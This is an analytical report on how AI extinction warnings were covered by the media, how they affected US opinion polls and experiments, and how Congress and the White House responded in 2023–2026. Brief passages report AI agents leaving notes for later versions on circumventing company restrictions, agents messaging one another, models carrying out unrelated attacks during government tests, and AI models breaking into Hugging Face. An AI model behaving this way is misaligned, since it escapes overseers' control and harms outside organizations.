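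Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". In his view, Axios had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its reporting.

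Amodei had a good case against the headline, which changed "some decision-making power" in Mills's first sentence to "surrendering human free will". None of the remarks she quoted went that far, and some were predictions or possibilities, not recommendations.

Amodei's case against the article itself is weaker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, although he cited essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight. His distinction between governing and completing a task works for the self-driving car but not for an AI that distributes a country's resources, because deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. He had raised that only as one possible future, but saying whether he would welcome it would have been more useful to a legislator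 than a denial about free will.

Mills compared what insiders had told her with Amodei's record rather than only relaying a company's claims. But the article also gave OpenAI and Meta a chance to present themselves as defenders of humanity against a competitor. The statements she quoted from Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang did not name Anthropic, and readers would have needed the full context of each remark to judge how deep the disagreement was.

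### Who pays for the coverage

Groups worried about extinction from AI now pay online creators to spread their warnings. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One of its paid collaborations with a YouTuber got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, requires creators to devote 60% of their output during the program to AI's effects on society, which can include jobs as well as catastrophe.

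Creators don't always agree with the message they are paid to promote. Hank Green, who made the sponsored post for SciShow, said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Sponsorship still draws attention to the message, and a viewer who sees five sponsored videos about rogue AI may mistake them for five independent opinions, which is how a cascade starts.

Companies court creators too, though there is less public information about what they pay. OpenAI took influencers on a "Summer Club" trip in 2026, which backfired when other users mocked it, according to a Verge report that Transformer relayed. The trip promoted the company, which is not quite the same as paying for videos that say AI is safe. The industry's larger political spending goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies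 of President Trump call the safety groups "doomers" and say their rules would favor Anthropic.

Philanthropists also pay for journalism about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in established newsrooms and publishes Transformer. The center's donors have included Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic and one of the AI safety movement's biggest donors. The Tow and MacArthur foundations have helped fund work on how AI affects the press, including Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero* (2025), a study of publishers' dealings with AI companies. A grant may influence which subjects a reporter covers even if the donor never sees a draft.

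Many publishers earn money from the labs. The Inquirer's article on paid creators discloses that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed in January 2025 to help pay for Axios's local newsletters in four more cities. Anyone reading an Axios story in which OpenAI's executives criticize Anthropic would want to know about this funding. Other publishers have the opposite interest. *The New York Times*, for example, is suing OpenAI for using its articles without permission.

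Publishers can also benefit from being cited by chatbots. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, found that AI companies pay some news outlets and give them priority in their tools, while using other outlets' work for free. A publisher that hopes for this priority has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Little evidence so far suggests that these deals have made coverage gentler. The Post's editorial board blamed the labs for the break-ins despite the paper's partnership, and Axios has regularly published unflattering stories about OpenAI. But a few harsh articles don't prove that the deals have no effect, because people outside a newsroom don't see the stories its editors reject.

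Personal ties are easier to disclose. Platformer's column on the Hugging Face incident opens by disclosing Newton's engagement to an Anthropic employee and links to a longer statement. *Fortune* added a note to Lichtenberg's article saying that its journalists had used generative AI for research and that an editor had checked the facts. Such disclosures help readers allow for a possible bias, though they don't remove it.

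### Telling checking from relaying

The best reporting of 2026 went beyond what the companies had published. In July, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around the company's internal restrictions. Some of Platformer's readers dismissed the story as marketing. Within two weeks, OpenAI told a security conference that its agents had been leaving one another messages. The Economist also examined the suspicion that such warnings were marketing, using evidence from outside the companies. It pointed out that British government testers had seen the latest OpenAI and Anthropic systems carry out 19 attacks on people and organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. Axios later reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies doubted whether some unreleased models could ever be safely released.

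These examples show that reporters can check the labs, but not how often they do. Existing studies measure topics, tone and sources, and a story that repeats a press release can score the same on all three as one that took a month to verify.

A better study would start with claims instead of articles. Researchers could list 200 factual claims that labs and insiders made in a year, including both warnings and reassurances, and find every news story that repeated them. Two people working separately would record whether each reporter had obtained a document, found a source with independent access or tried the model, and whether the story kept the original caveats. The researchers could then compare outlets with licensing deals to those without.

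The most useful claims to study would be those that later evidence settled. OpenAI's July 21 account of the Hugging Face incident is a good candidate, because the company and the outside researchers corrected and extended it five weeks later. The stories published during those five weeks would show how many reporters repeated OpenAI's version as fact, how many attributed it to the company and how many found something missing. This method would miss stories that reporters dropped because a claim turned out to be false, so a few newsrooms would also have to keep a record of those.

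## Whether warnings change public opinion

Jacob Coxon's post on X got over 140 million views, but we can't tell from the view count whether it changed anyone's mind. Researchers can test a warning's effect with an experiment in which they choose at random who reads it. Readers and non-readers should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their later answers most likely comes from the warning. Polls are much worse at isolating the effect of a single message, though they do show what people think outside an experiment.

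### Five headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run online between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

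The researchers assigned participants at random to four main groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about harms that AI is already doing, a third read about its benefits, and the last read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

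The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These are modest shifts, about 7% and 6% of the distance between the ends of the scale. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the shift was only 0.31 points and could have been chance once the researchers corrected for the number of predictions they were testing. (They had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many, some would look true by luck.)

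Concern about present harms did not reliably fall.

| How people rated present harms after reading about extinction | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
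| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

The drop of 0.42 points is the only result here that supports the distraction argument. It disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people three weeks later. The repeat included no British participants, so it doesn't completely rule out an effect in Britain. Even people who had just read about extinction thought it was less likely than present harms.

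### Distraction in newsrooms and legislatures

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals worry less about biased software or lost jobs. Polls also suggest that worries about extinction and about these other harms can grow together. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

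The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, concluding that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". That is too strong, because people can rate themselves very worried about everything at once, while newspapers have limited space and committees have limited time. Critics such as Emily Bender have mostly complained about what journalists, executives and officials choose to discuss, which the experiments did not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, accepts that the finding counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention an open question.

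Researchers could test whether extinction warnings affect newspaper coverage of other AI problems by counting stories about, say, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition in the weeks before and after a big extinction story. To test the effect on politicians, they could send different briefings to randomly chosen officials and see which problems those officials later raised. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023, so at least some officials will answer questions about AI. Adding a randomly assigned warning to such a survey would be cheap.

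### Jobs, children or extinction

Campaigners also want to know whether warning about extinction works better than warning about something else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

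Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. All three are plausible, but the message test can't distinguish between them.

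The test also can't show that any message changed anyone's mind, because everyone compared the same set of messages and there was no control group. Whatever their ranking, all of the messages could have been persuasive, or none of them. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

Jobs ranked first, but that is less useful to campaigners than it looks. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

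The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want to mobilize the public. They believe the existential risk is real and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They therefore had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, although Seismic had already been arguing for more down-to-earth messages.

A British randomized trial came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies social movements, reported in March 2026 that it had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. These are index scores, not percentages of people. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may help explain why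 protests against data centers draw more people than protests about superintelligence.

Both studies came before the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into real companies. Extinction may have been a weak message partly because nothing in the news resembled it, so both tests are worth repeating.

### An evening at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues doubted that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would work on most people. That is the title of a book co-written by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who presented it at Harvard on March 11, 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought on arrival and at the end.

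Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 (61%) gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

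| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The talk seems to have had the most effect on newcomers. The apparent reversal among experts comes from only two people, so it means very little. Participants also reported their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known beforehand.

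This audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about the end of the world are probably more open to the idea than most.

The study also had no control group. Attendees who had just spent an hour hearing about the subject may have felt some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and they would include anyone who left early because they were unconvinced. Respondents also chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, so a change from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points. Finally, Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

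The average change was about 6% of the scale, similar to the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines. The comparison is rough because the questions and audiences were so different. Still, an hour with one of the most committed advocates of the extinction argument did not win over large numbers of people, even in a friendly audience.

### Messengers, parties and time

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares varied who delivered the warning, so a legislator can't learn from their results whether Coxon was more convincing than Dario Amodei would have been, or whether giving up his shares made a difference. Researchers could easily test this by showing participants the same text under different names.

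Party endorsements may matter more than the content of a warning. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students a welfare policy and told them which party supported it. The students mostly followed their party, almost regardless of how generous the policy was. If people form opinions about AI the same way, Ted Cruz's alarm at Coxon's post could have moved more Republicans than the post itself.

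Persuasion can also wear off quickly. During the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized where and when a candidate's television ads ran. The ads had a strong effect on voters, but most of it disappeared within about a week. Kestin and Soares surveyed people on the same evening, and Hoes and Gilardi used new participants for each experiment, so neither study shows how long the effect of a warning lasts.

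Future experiments also need a better control. Participants who read nothing differ from the others in two ways, since they have seen no warning and have not been thinking about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that avoided this by randomly assigning AI experts to read either one of several warnings or a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

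### Polls after the September warnings

Politico published the best-known poll on September 16, 2026, eight days after Coxon's post. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that the poll surveyed over 2,000 adults and that 17% were "almost certain" AI could wipe out humanity. Only 22% put the risk at very small or none. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance.

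"Terrified" is Landymore's word, and a person who sees a moderate chance of something may not be terrified of it. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning, so one respondent might have had 5% in mind and another 40%.

Other polls have produced very different figures for what sounds like the same belief. In a survey by the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). YouGov (2025) asked how concerned people were, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned.

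| Poll | What respondents said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of it is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 43% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that it could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

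The wording alone might fully explain why fear of extinction appears in these results to have more than doubled over the summer of 2026. Being concerned that something "could potentially" happen is a much weaker commitment than thinking it likely.

The same problem affects support for a pause. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development outright, including 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only cautious option seem to prefer a milder one when it is offered.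 An advocate could accurately cite 30% or 48% support for a pause, or 77% support for either stopping or slowing development.

The polls on whether AI is developing too fast are even harder to compare. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents said it was, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported that half of voters said so in September. Earlier in the year, the figure was 59% in a Fox News poll (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 44% in a Politico poll (*Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms*, 2026) and 71% in a YouGov poll for *The Economist* (YouGov, 2026).

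| Poll (2026) | AI is developing too fast |
|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% |
| Politico, April | 44% |
| *The Economist*, May | 71% |
| Poll reported by Gold, September | 50% |
| AP-NORC, October | 64% |

October's results can't be reliably compared with April's or May's. Comparing October with April suggests that 20% of the country changed its mind, while comparing October with May suggests that people calmed down. In *The Economist*'s poll, the three answers (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 100%, so hardly anyone can have been left undecided. Politico's 44% was only the most popular answer. The polls also differed in whether they surveyed voters or all adults.

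It helps to know who paid for a poll. News organizations were behind most of these, though Quinnipiac is a university. The firm Public First conducted Politico's poll in April, and AP-NORC is a joint project of the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. News organizations benefit more from a dramatic number than from any particular answer. Advocacy groups have a more direct interest in the result. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, commissioned a poll in which 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The poll used a statement written by the Center for AI Safety, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them. Four months later, YouGov (2023) asked a more neutral question and found that 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race.

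Politico also asked about motives, and only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, so this view is more common among commentators than among the public. Landymore infers that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", but most Americans distrust those leaders. People can think AI is dangerous without trusting executives, and many thought so before they had heard of Coxon.

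### Questions that pollsters repeated

To detect a change, a pollster has to ask the same question in the same way before and after. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such data on AI is rare.

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March 2026, and again at the end of September, whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share choosing harm was 55% in March and 53% in September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so sampling error could hide a small rise, but a large one is unlikely. Opinion moved much less in these six months, which included the famous warnings, than between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share rose from 44% to 55%.

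That result is better evidence of people's views on chatbots and jobs than of their views on extinction, since someone might find AI useful every day and also expect it to kill everyone. The March and September polls also both found that 38% were "very concerned", but these figures are not comparable because the first measures concern about AI in general and the second about human survival.

YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction from AI. It asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race".

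| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern about AI fell by about ten points in the year and a half after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so prominent warnings evidently don't keep people worried on their own. The spring 2023 figure comes from YouGov. After critics objected to the original survey, YouGov ran the question again with changes and got much the same answer, so small changes in wording don't always matter. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the late 2024 figure. YouGov's March 2026 result of 41% doesn't continue this series, because that survey asked about "a technology" and not about AI.

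By September 2026 the political pattern had changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Liberals could have changed their minds at any point in those three years. If the content of the warnings alone had persuaded people, some conservatives should have become more worried too. Party loyalty is a more likely explanation, perhaps because liberals came to associate the AI industry with President Trump. The ten-point gap between Harris and Trump voters in Politico's poll suggests that the partisan divide is smaller on some questions.

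There is some evidence that concern has risen recently. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll for *The Economist* on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If concern did jump in September, it may have done so only for the risks that Coxon wrote about, without changing opinions of everyday AI, which would be consistent with Quinnipiac's flat result.

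Broader measures had already leveled off. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT was spreading and the first big warnings appeared during that period, so the figures can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of hearing about its dangers. YouGov (2026) found that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% around the start of April 2026.

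Public demand for regulation predates the September warnings. In the same April survey, 75% of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated, including 48% who wanted it much more regulated. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The warnings can't explain much of a majority that already existed, though they may have made it more vocal.

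### Belief without priority

A majority is of limited use to a legislator if few of its members vote on the issue. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and found that 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

About 2% of voters (27% minus 25%), or roughly 60 people in the sample, both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top issues. They were about 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among the 73% who did not, about 5% ranked AI that highly, or roughly 4% of all voters. With rounding and such small numbers, the gap could easily be chance. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

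Most of the voters who prioritized AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs, power bills or their children. This fits the message tests, in which warnings about more immediate harms did better than warnings about extinction.

The Argument was unfair to say in its headline that the other believers "don't care". Each voter could name only two issues, so someone worried about rent and medical bills had no room left for AI. A voter might also think extinction is likely but distant, see no difference between the parties on AI, or assume that nothing can be done. Some people probably also tell pollsters that extinction is likely without having thought about it much. It is hard to believe that the 17% in Politico's poll who were "almost certain" were all living as if they expected extinction.

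Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. The poll offers slight evidence for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. If Jain is right, a serious AI accident would raise the 6% much faster than resignation letters would.

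### A survey that could settle it

The Argument's June poll makes a good baseline because it came before both the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings. Repeating its two questions word for word, with the same kind of sample, would show what changed. The 27% would rise if people had changed their minds about the danger, while only the 6% would rise if they had just started paying attention. Campaigners should care most about the 2% overlap, which would show whether people who fear extinction had begun to treat it as a political issue.

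Two polls of 3,000 voters could detect a change of a little over two points in the 27% figure and a little over one point in the 6% figure. After weighting, the changes would have to be somewhat larger to be detected. The question about top issues would have to come before any mention of AI, because questions about AI remind people that they are supposed to care about it.

This would still not show what caused the change, because the hacks, Coxon's post, Amodei's call for a slowdown and the midterm campaign all came within a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center is well placed to investigate, because it asked the same core questions about AI in two surveys before September 2026 and draws its respondents from a standing panel. If it could question some of the same people again, it could see whether those who had heard of Coxon changed their views more than those who had not. People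 who follow the news also differ from others in other ways, so the center should also show one of the September warnings to a randomly chosen half of the panel and question everyone again a few months later. This would test whether any effect lasts, which the existing experiments do not do.

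## Whether public attention changes legislation

A warning can change the law without changing public opinion, because a senator who sees a post reach 100 million people may act before anyone polls voters about it. Since ChatGPT launched, the dangers of AI have attracted heavy public attention in three periods. Only the second clearly led to American laws on frontier AI that are still in force.

| Period | What drew attention | Official response | Binding result |
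|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT, the pause letter, the extinction statement | Senate hearings, voluntary commitments, an executive order | The order, for under 15 months, and new rules in the EU's AI Act |
| 2024–2025 | Fights over SB 1047 and over a federal ban on state AI laws | A veto in California, a 99–1 vote in the Senate | SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York |
| July–December 2026 | Break-ins by AI models, Coxon's resignation | Letters, bills, a White House accord | No federal law by December 4 |

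### 2023: hearings and an executive order

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no lab stopped. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

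Legislators talked about AI much more in 2023. Stanford University's AI Index counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislatures around the world, up from 1,247 in 2022, and AI bills in Congress rose from 88 to 181. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* noted in the fall that Congress had not voted on any significant AI legislation that year. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held private forums on AI. More than 60 senators took part, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and the forums produced a framework but no law.

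The White House could act without a vote. In July 2023, it obtained safety commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* describes these as non-binding and limited to future models more powerful than any then available. In October, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. That order was binding, but Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A small part of it survives in California law, because SB 53 uses the same threshold.

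Public attention had a more lasting effect in Europe. According to CSIS, the European Union "scrambled" to make its AI Act cover generative models. Negotiators had been working on that law since 2021, so the excitement over ChatGPT changed a bill that was already on its way to passing. Congress had no comparable bill to amend. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a burst of attention tends to produce a law only when somebody already has a proposal ready, and the events of 2023 fit his theory well.

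### 2024 and 2025: a veto, a 99–1 vote and SB 53

SB 1047 would have let California sue developers whose carelessness with very large models led to a catastrophe. It attracted national attention in 2024, with Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk in favor and OpenAI, Meta and Nancy Pelosi against. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to that controversy. One of them, SB 53, became law with much less publicity.

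SB 1047 drew more public attention than SB 53 and failed, but it may have helped bring about SB 53. That law grew out of the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, and he might never have asked for one without the fight over the earlier bill. Still, the public wasn't especially frightened at the time. In every YouGov poll on the question in 2024 and 2025, concern about extinction from AI was lower than in spring 2023.

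Congress almost made both state laws pointless. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senate rules restrict such bills to budgetary matters, so the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, changed the text to require states that wanted broadband money to comply with the moratorium (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

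The News International correctly describes the vote as a defeat for Cruz, but he had joined the 99 after a compromise collapsed. The margin therefore exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. The moratorium's opponents included Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices, and most of them had concerns other than extinction. Their victory left states free to enact SB 53 that September and the RAISE Act in December.

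### Which bills came before Coxon's post

Several of the bills that people associate with the September 2026 warnings are older than the warnings.

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Coxon's post (September 8, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Compulsory testing of advanced AI by the Energy Department | Hawley, Blumenthal | A year later |
| July 23, 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Later |
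| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, original version | Obernolte, Trahan and others | Later |
| By September 4, 2026 | Ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause | Sanders, Casar | Days later |
| September 29, 2026 | AI Safety Board | Warner, Schatz | Earlier |
| November 19, 2026 | SAFE AI Act, outline | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Earlier |
| By December 4, 2026 | MONITOR Act | Schiff | Earlier |
| By December 4, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan | Earlier |

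Official interest in frontier AI had been growing since the spring. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. He saw this shift most clearly in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws.

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes one that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented the bill as a response to the incident. Two days is very little time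 to draft a bill and find a cosponsor in the other party, so the hack probably affected the bill's timing more than its text.

This is even clearer for the FRONTIER Act. According to Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors had developed it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the package's main provisions as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The package would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

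By early September the momentum in Congress had gone. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) appeared on September 4, four days before Coxon's post. When Irwin asked people on Capitol Hill whether Congress might respond to the summer's incidents, the typical answer was "I'll tell you if I have something." Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Lori Trahan had each called for hearings, and 20 representatives had signed a letter asking for them, but no committee was preparing any. Members were busy with a budget bill, a war with Iran and their own campaigns.

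### The weeks after Coxon's post

Cruz and Chris Murphy expressed alarm within a day. Josh Hawley cited Coxon and Evan Hubinger in his mid-September letter to OpenAI and extended his inquiry from the Hugging Face hack to "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (CyberScoop, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

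The strongest claim for the post's influence comes from The News International, which credited Coxon with getting Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar "onto the same piece of legislation" in the Senate. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

That claim is hard to accept. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill builds on one that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress. A week after the post, they had not released it, and Thune, who as majority leader controls the Senate's schedule, wasn't sure it would get "any traction". Cruz was still working on it at the end of the month. The post may have made the senators hurry, but Thune and Klobuchar had already been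 working together for years.

The people with the most control over whether a bill passes were unmoved. Trump called the issue a "hoax" on September 14 and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson thought the industry's fears of extinction were overstated and that companies could "self-police". Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the warnings were meeting firm political resistance in Washington.

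Outside groups tried to turn the attention into specific demands. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition argued that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts together required a strong response. It wanted binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

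On September 29, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, and required labs to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, three weeks after sharing Murphy's alarm. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board too much authority and wanted a federal law to also address the "patchwork" of state laws. Warner probably never expected the bill to pass this way, but he did make Cruz say publicly what he would not support.

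### The White House accord

While Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, Trump was having lunch with the heads of the AI companies. Later that day he published an agreement with six of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

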